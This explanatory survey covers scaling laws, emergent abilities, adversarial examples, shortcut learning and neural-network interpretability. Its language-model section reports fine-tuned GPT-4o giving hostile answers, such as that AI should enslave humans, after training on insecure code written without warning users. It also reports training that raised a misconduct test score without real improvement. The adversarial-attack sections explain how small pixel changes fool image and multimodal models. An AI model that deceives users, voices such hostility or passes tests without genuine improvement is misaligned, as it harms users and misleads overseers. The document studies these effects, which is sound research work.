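Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the examples Wei's group had marked as emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple choice. That percentage would be weaker evidence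 if most of the tasks used those scores, but rescoring the same answers directly tests the effect of the scoring method.

### Which cases does the reply leave open?

The reply explains why a curve looks abrupt, but it doesn't make strict scoring wrong. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so someone who needs correct sums will see a sudden improvement. A smooth measure helps developers forecast only if they also know how to convert it into the score they care about.

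For multiple-choice questions, that conversion is difficult. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks. In one science test, the log probability of the correct answer followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 per cent of the questions. The share fell to about 40 per cent when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed answers, because the probabilities of the wrong answers also change with model size. If the right answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.04 while a wrong answer's rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the model switches to the wrong answer even though it now gives the right one a higher probability. The Brier score, a smooth measure that had removed some jumps in the 2023 study,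 did not restore the correlation with compute.

Some abilities also stay at chance on smooth measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, however, accuracy stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and so did the probability of the correct answer. (This threshold applies to their text and tokens, so it isn't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94.)

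After that point, performance climbed gradually, so Du's group found a bend in the curve rather than a jump. The bend still makes forecasting difficult, because results from models on the flat part don't show where that part ends. The bend also doesn't establish that the knowledge appeared suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that some supposedly emergent abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and working out the task from examples in the prompt. A model might know many of the answers before it can handle the format of the test.

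A network's architecture can set a real threshold for solving a task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the task's difficulty. A shallower transformer would fail however its answers were scored, but few useful tasks have such a clear minimum depth.

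*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These jumps occurred while a network was being trained, so they don't show that abilities jump as networks get larger.

More recent work covers a wider range of tests but has not settled the question. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) covers tests in which a model writes its answer instead of choosing one. Developers now also train models further by reinforcement learning and let them search for solutions while answering, as the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. A formula for the pretraining loss does not account for either practice.

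### Carrying settings from small networks to large ones

A scaling law assumes that the large network is trained with good settings, such as a well-chosen learning rate. Trying many values at full size would take too much compute, and in an ordinary network the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so the best value for a small network is too high for a wider one.

A unit adds up its inputs, so the same change to every weight has a larger effect in a wider network. Suppose one training step raises every incoming weight by 0.001 and every input is 1. With 100 inputs the unit's total rises by 0.1, but with 10,000 inputs it rises by 10, which would destabilise training. Dividing the step by the number of inputs keeps the change in the total the same at any width. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, provides such a rule for the learning rate and starting weights of each kind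 of layer, so that features change at the same rate at any width.

Developers can then tune a narrow network and use the same basic learning rate for a wide one. Simon and colleagues show a 2022 experiment with transformers trained on Wikipedia articles, in which the best learning rate shifted with width under the usual rules but stayed nearly constant under μP. They acknowledge that the theory describes the limit of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. For depth, researchers have two competing rules and do not yet know which matters more.

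With stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the course of training nearly unchanged. For optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, theory suggests that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size.

### Is a mechanics of learning emerging?

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the start of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. Like mechanics in physics, it would predict overall quantities, such as the loss, from the forces at work in training, without tracking every weight. Their evidence includes simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, and rules such as μP for choosing settings. They also point to simple laws found by experiment and to similarities between networks trained on different data.

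One of those laws uses the learning rate to predict, before training, how high the curvature of the loss will rise. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives −0.9, so the steps overshoot but still converge, while a curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so they diverge. The steps converge only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 in this case. When researchers trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the images at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. Theorists can explain why the curvature stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

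The scaling law is a weaker example of theory because researchers have to measure its exponents. Simon and colleagues concede that no existing framework can reliably derive the exponents from the data and architecture. They list this derivation as one of ten open problems they expect theorists to solve within a decade.

Simon and colleagues also answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory, saying that large, successful networks are recent and that experiments on them are quick. They address the objection that language models are too complex as well. They expect a full theory of these models to take a long time, but μP shows that a theory of one part can already be useful.

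Another objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to do so alone, but that is a guess about the pace of progress. Their stronger reply is that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, whoever discovers it.

The most serious objection for forecasting is that a theory of weights and losses is too far removed from what a model does, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities and goals to psychology, and expect to need all three. Even a theory that derived the scaling exponents from the training text would predict only an average over tokens, not which exam questions the model could answer.

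## Why do networks fail in ways their test scores do not show?

A test score estimates how often a network will be right on new inputs from the same source as its training examples. It reveals much less about other inputs, because training chooses features only for their effect on the loss. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs using two features, shape and fur texture, each of which is 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". The output is w1·shape + w2·texture, and the target is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. In ordinary photographs the two features agree, so any two weights that add up to 1 give a loss of 0:

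| Weights (shape, texture) | Ordinary cat | Ordinary dog | Cat's shape, dog's texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

No test on ordinary photographs can tell these three networks apart.

### Adversarial examples

A year after AlexNet's victory, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changing a photograph's pixels so slightly that people could hardly see the difference could make AlexNet misclassify it. They called the altered images adversarial examples. To make one, a program keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the pixels, to find the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled every altered image "ostrich".

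The changes have to be chosen carefully. On MNIST, altering each pixel by a typical 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, made a small network misclassify every digit. Random noise many times stronger left the digits barely readable to people, but the network still classified half of them correctly. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so they can't simply be accidents of one training run.

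Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the cause is the weighted sum itself. If a program shifts each of n inputs by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have an average size of m, the sum rises by

ε · m · n.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the weights on those inputs average 0.01 in size, shifting each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the weighted sum by about 15. If that sum were a category's score in a final softmax, the shift would multiply the category's probability relative to any other by more than three million. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically changing the sum by about 0.04.

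The program uses a single run of backpropagation to compute the gradient of a deep network's loss with respect to every pixel, then shifts each pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. A shift of 0.007 per pixel changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph. On MNIST, a shift of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

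The linear account can't be exactly right. A ReLU network's output consists of many linear pieces, and the simplest version of the account assumes that an image and its altered copy lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the output bends more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Small shifts can still add up across many pieces if the slopes stay similar, and the attack works. But the account does not explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

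### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks respond to these patterns because the patterns help to classify images. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the most damaging small change to the image. A feature that is 0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats is useful. If an invisible change to the pixels can shift it by 0.5, it isn't robust, because the change turns a dog's 0.3 into −0.2. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, since both lower the loss.

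To test this, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a new category at random, altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the image to that category, and then labelled it with that category. A picture that looks like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these images, nearly all of which looked mislabelled, and tested it on normal images with their normal labels. It was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Only the invisible changes linked the training images to their labels, so the changes used to make a network see a cat must contain patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

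A little visible information might have leaked into the random labels. A second version of the experiment rules this out by always giving a category the same wrong label, for example labelling every dog "cat". A network that learned from visible features would label real dogs as cats and score close to zero, but the new network still scored 43.7 per cent.

This is strong evidence that many adversarial examples exploit predictive features, but not that all do. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples that contain no such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) classifies these as "adversarial bugs", a separate type that comes from blind spots in one network's weights.

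### How robust are the best systems?

The main defence is adversarial training, which alters the training images to raise the loss as much as possible and then trains the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to cut their network's error on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

More than a decade later, the problem remains unsolved. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6 per cent of normal images and 75.3 per cent of images under attack, when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The best ordinary network is right on 99.5 per cent of normal images, so robustness comes with lower accuracy on those images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026)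 report that four leading robust networks scored between 71.0 and 79.7 per cent on normal ImageNet images and between 42.2 and 62.3 per cent under attack, with changes of up to 4 steps. General-purpose models are vulnerable too. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT, Gemini and Claude models describe an altered photograph of a pizza as elephants.

Robust networks also don't necessarily classify pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust networks disagreed, for instance with one favouring "lion" and the other "race car", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to divide it from another. The design guarantees an average of exactly half, because whichever label a person picks, one network of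 the pair agrees and the other does not. A better measure comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They matched a participant's choice 67.3 per cent of the time on average, whereas two participants agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

### Shortcuts and texture

Networks can also fail when nobody is trying to fool them, for example by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people want to use the network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the spots they already suspected, so the ink predicted cancer in the training photographs and in any test photographs from the same clinics.

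Texture is the best-known candidate for a shortcut in ImageNet networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9 per cent for people, 42.9 per cent for AlexNet and 22.1 per cent for a 50-layer residual network.

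A network can do well on ImageNet without learning overall shape. One limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, with no information about how they fit together, still reached a top-5 accuracy of 70 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. When the same 50-layer design was trained on these pictures, it classified images by shape rather than texture 81 per cent of the time. The preference for texture therefore came more from the training images than from the architecture.

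In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding. They point out that texture covered the background as well as the object in the combined pictures, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. They removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. Smoothing away texture left a standard 50-layer network with 80 per cent of its original accuracy. Cutting the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as ears and wheels, left the network with 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent of theirs.

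The two papers' findings agree more than their titles suggest. In both experiments, the network depended on small-scale detail much more than people did, whether that detail counts as texture or as local shape. In both, changing the training also changed what the network relied on. For example, a modern training recipe raised the 28 per cent figure to 62 per cent with the same architecture.

### A second ImageNet test set

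Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether networks score as well on new images that are as similar as possible to the original test images. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as ImageNet and had online workers check them in the same way. Every network did worse, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, and chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

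Recht and colleagues thought networks scored lower on the new images because those images were slightly harder. When they kept only the photographs that the most workers had accepted, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. If newer networks had gained their high scores through years of tuning on the same test images, they should have lost more on the new images than older networks did. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones.

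Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed most of the drop to statistical bias. Recht's group had about ten workers judge each image's label, and matched new images to old ones by the share who accepted it. A doubtful image sometimes gets nine votes out of ten by luck, and unfiltered web images include more doubtful ones than ImageNet does. The new images were therefore less clear than the old ones, even though their measured shares matched. With 40 workers per image, the average share was 85.2 per cent for the old images and 80.7 per cent for the new. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained.

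The new test set is therefore weaker evidence of hidden failure than its fame suggests. It supports using test scores to rank networks, but an accuracy of 83 per cent depends heavily on how people selected the images.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The ranking of networks can break down when the images change more. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same 50-layer network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. They then tested all 50 on altered copies of the test images:

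| Images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks performed almost identically on ordinary images, but their performance varied 24 times as much on pixelated ones. Their ordinary scores gave no clear indication of which would do better. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and procedure allow many solutions with equal test scores, and an arbitrary factor determines which one training produces. In the cat and dog example, both weights always receive the same gradient, so training never changes the difference between them. Whether the trained network relies on shape or texture depends entirely on its random starting weights.

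In the surgical ink case, using the ink lowered the loss, so any well-trained network would have learned to use it. An underspecified network, by contrast, might have learned something better and had the same test score, so researchers could use further tests to find the better networks. Larger networks have the same problem. When the team took a network pretrained on 300 million images and fine-tuned it 30 times, accuracy varied by 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on low-contrast ones.

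The team found similar differences in a medical system. Ten networks for detecting eye disease, identical except for the seed used in fine-tuning, varied more in performance on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. That test had only 287 pictures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Language models

D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models had nearly equal test scores, between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

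Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Fine-tuning on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

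The code alone therefore can't be the cause. A model can lower the loss on the original examples by becoming more likely to write insecure code or to act against the user in general. Those examples don't rule out the second change, but when the user asks for insecure code as teaching material, writing it is helpful.

Training can also improve a model's behaviour on a test without improving it elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the model's own misconduct in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on situations that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but did not improve results in separate audits.

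Jack Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less encouraging overall. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. This is compatible with the account of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found training that failed to generalize. Developers cannot yet reliably tell from the training examples how far their effect will spread.

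### Did hand-designed systems fail too?

A defender of learned features can reply that older systems had the same weaknesses, and for adversarial examples this is at least partly true. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a classifier that told 3s from 7s using a single weighted sum of pixels, and small shifts in pixel values raised its error from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Szegedy and colleagues found that a lightly regularised linear classifier could be fooled by changes about as small as those that fooled their networks. Neither classifier learned features, but both worked on raw pixels rather than on descriptors such as SIFT.

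Recht and colleagues tested a system with hand-designed features directly, by running Fisher vectors on their new ImageNet images:

| System | Original images | New images | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 31% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 22% |
| 152-layer residual network | 78.3% | 67.0% | 14% |
| Best network on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 13% |

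The Fisher vectors, which are hand-designed features, lost about as many points as the networks and a larger share of their accuracy. This result doesn't support the idea that learned features made the problem worse. It also doesn't establish that hand-designed features are more fragile, because the Fisher vector system was a weak version, with top-5 accuracy 17 points below the published figure, and the weaker networks also lost a larger share of their accuracy. When Donahue and colleagues moved from product photographs to webcam pictures, the hand-designed features did far worse than the learned ones.

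Fisher vector systems also relied on shortcuts. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* describes one that recognised many horses by a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the image, because about a fifth of the horse photographs in its training set carried it. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the system's answer to "horse".

The reply is therefore largely right about how often systems fail, but hand-designed features let a designer rule out some failures in advance. A system that discards colour can't rely on a colour that happens to accompany a category, and brightening every pixel equally can't change a SIFT descriptor. Nobody can rule out failures this way for learned features just by knowing how the network was trained. Even in the older systems, these guarantees covered only the features, not the classifier trained on them. Training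 still set the weights on the Fisher vector's entries to reduce the loss, and relying on the source tag helped reduce it.

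## Can people read what a trained network has learned?

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can print every weight and repeat every multiplication, but there is no record of what any weight is for. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* states that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why that mathematics produces the behaviour they see. Interpretability researchers study a network's weights and unit outputs to work out what it has learned. They usually call a hidden unit a neuron.

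### From filters to circuits

The first layer of an image network is easy to read. Each of AlexNet's first-layer filters has one weight for every colour value in its window, so its weights can be shown as a small colour picture. Most show either stripes, in filters that detect edges at a particular angle, or blobs of colour. The network was split across two graphics cards, and the filters on one mostly ignored colour while those on the other mostly responded to it. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw this division in every training run, whatever the starting weights.

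Filters in later layers take in the outputs of other filters instead of pixels, so their weights can't be read as pictures. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus instead traced a filter's response back to the photograph. Their program keeps one strong response, sets every other response in that layer to 0, and runs the network in reverse. Where a pooling layer had kept the largest of several numbers, the program puts that number back in its original position. This produces a picture of the parts of the photograph that caused the response.

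Zeiler and Fergus's visualizations showed that, in their version of AlexNet, the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer filter seemed to have nothing in common, but the visualizations showed that the filter was responding to grass in the background. They also showed that AlexNet's first layer missed medium-sized detail, so Zeiler and Fergus made its filters smaller, which reduced the network's error.

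Feature visualisation starts from random pixels rather than a photograph and changes them step by step to raise the output of one neuron, using the same kind of gradient as an adversarial attack. The result usually looks like noise unless the method also favours natural-looking images, for example by requiring the neuron to respond even when the image shifts slightly.

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI moved from studying single neurons to studying the connections between them. Their essay *Zoom In* examined GoogLeNet, which interpretability researchers call InceptionV1, and described "circuits", small groups of neurons whose weights carry out a recognisable step. One neuron detects cars by combining earlier neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies. Windows excite it in the upper part of its field of view and inhibit it in the lower part, while wheels do the opposite.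 If each weight were 1 or −1, an upright car would score 2 (1 for its windows and 1 for its wheels), and an upside-down car would score −2. A person can read the rule "windows above wheels" from these weights, although no designer put it there.

### Three features in two dimensions

Other neurons in the same network were harder to label. The most famous, 4e:55, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because a connection from a "cat or car" neuron could be there because of either cats or cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes them as a significant barrier to the original circuits project.

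The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. A 2022 study in Anthropic's research collection, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, examined superposition in networks small enough to understand fully.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to record three features, A, B and C. It can give them three directions 120° apart:

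A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer stores the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. The next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the stored numbers with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU:

| Features present | Stored numbers | Readings for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
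| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, because the ReLU removes the negative overlap with the other two. It recovers two features together at half strength, and all three cancel out. If each feature is present in 1 input out of 100, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000, so the network can represent a third feature with few errors. But neither neuron corresponds to a single feature any more. For example, the second neuron is positive for B and negative for C.

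*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without such crowding. Two features represented by two neurons could have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular and so don't interfere, yet both neurons would respond to both features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and not neurons, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes the list of outputs x from a layer, computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, and uses those to rebuild x as a sum of learned directions. Training reduces

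(squared error of the rebuilt x) + λ · (sum of the feature strengths),

where λ is a constant the designer picks. The second term pushes most strengths to 0, so that each input uses only a few features. In the example above, an autoencoder with three features could recover A, B and C from the two neurons, as long as they mostly occurred one at a time.

Anthropic (2023) applied this method to a small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder split the layer into more than 4,000 features, many of them much easier to name than the neurons, such as those that responded to DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. The method also worked on InceptionV1, where it found detectors for curves at angles that no single neuron covered.

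However, the penalty on feature strengths can make the autoencoder learn a feature that the network does not have. Suppose A and B often occur together. Rebuilding (0.5, 0.87) from A and B takes a strength of 1 for each, a total of 2. A fourth feature that points straight at (0.5, 0.87) needs a total of only 1, so training favours adding it. Researchers have found related faults in real autoencoders. A feature can split into several narrower ones when the autoencoder gets larger. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, so that a feature for "words beginning with S" fails to respond to the word "short".

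Autoencoders also leave out part of what the network computes. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much by replacing the outputs of one layer of a language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders in several layers at once, which can make the predictions even worse.

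By 2025 many researchers were disappointed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text or to text with no visible connection to religion. Simpler methods usually did as well on practical tasks such as lie detection. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also score well on some common summary measures, so a good score doesn't prove that the features reflect anything the network learned.

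### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to write *Zoom In* and had started a project at OpenAI that in 2023 judged only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to be interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

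In most recent language models, a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". This makes the test easier to pass, because a neuron that responded to football when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two clean poles.

The tools and criteria changed along with the models, so the increase from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't measure how much more readable models have become. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that when Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools, about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Most of the increase therefore appeared without any change of model.

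Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also wrongly listed some of this neuron's responses as unrelated, because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

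The essay also reinterprets the cat and car neuron as a detector of V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. These new examples support the interpretation better than the old ones do, because "cats or cars" gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that both share the V shape.

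Cammarata calls the usual cause of such mixtures recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to related things as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes a stranger example of a neuron that responded to "pr", to encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both.

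An experiment on InceptionV1 tests superposition more directly. If networks mix unrelated features because they run out of neurons, smaller networks should mix them more. Cammarata trained improved versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them interpretable at every size. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in a version with a better architecture and the same size and data. This suggests that a shortage of neurons was not the main problem in that network. The result may not carry over to language models, which represent far more concepts than an image classifier with 1,000 categories.

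IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The objection is serious because someone who searches long enough can find a theme in almost any list. A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts how it will respond to text that wasn't used to write the description.

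### Testing descriptions of neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports tests of this kind on a later Qwen model. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random passages with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to any particular neuron, so even a vague description such as "biology" would often be enough. In a harder test, agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that were truly polysemantic.

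They also showed that the model depends mainly on strong responses, which are the easiest to describe. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron outputs to 0 on each pass, leaving out the neurons that are always active, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. But the weak responses clearly contribute to the model's performance. Under the corrected scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a rise of this size in a model with Chinchilla's loss is equivalent to training on roughly a sixth of the compute. The comparison is rough because the Qwen model and its text are different.

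In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues had already tested whether circuits of neurons need to be larger than circuits of autoencoder features. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with more than 450,000 neurons, and a grammar task. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". For each candidate circuit, they replaced the output of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also replaced only the outputs of neurons in the circuit, to check that little of the preference remained without it.

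A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly and was about as small as the circuits of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the output of each transformer layer's small two-layer network, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed most of the remaining gap with autoencoders. The experiment shows that few neurons matter for a simple grammatical choice, which makes reading them practical, but it doesn't test whether each of those neurons has one meaning.

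*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Bible. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, either for the program's name or for the author of the fourth Gospel, though it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

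This supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't confirm the 90 per cent, since it counts something else. The password and Gospel contexts share only a name, and Nanda and Cammarata disagree about whether cases like this count as one job or two. The evidence from the studies is much more consistent on a weaker claim, that single neurons are far more useful for reading language models than most researchers believed in 2023.

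### Do different networks learn the same things?

Reading a network takes a lot of work, so it matters whether the findings apply to other networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they increasingly do, because capable networks converge on similar representations even when they train on different kinds of data, such as photographs and text. On this view, the networks converge because they all model the same world that produced the data.

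Huh and colleagues compared language models with image networks using about 1,000 captioned pictures. They gave the pictures to the image network and the captions to the language model, then counted how many of each pair's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both networks' representations. Better language models agreed more with the image networks, although neither kind had trained on the other's data. The highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the similarity is real, but Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign of important differences.

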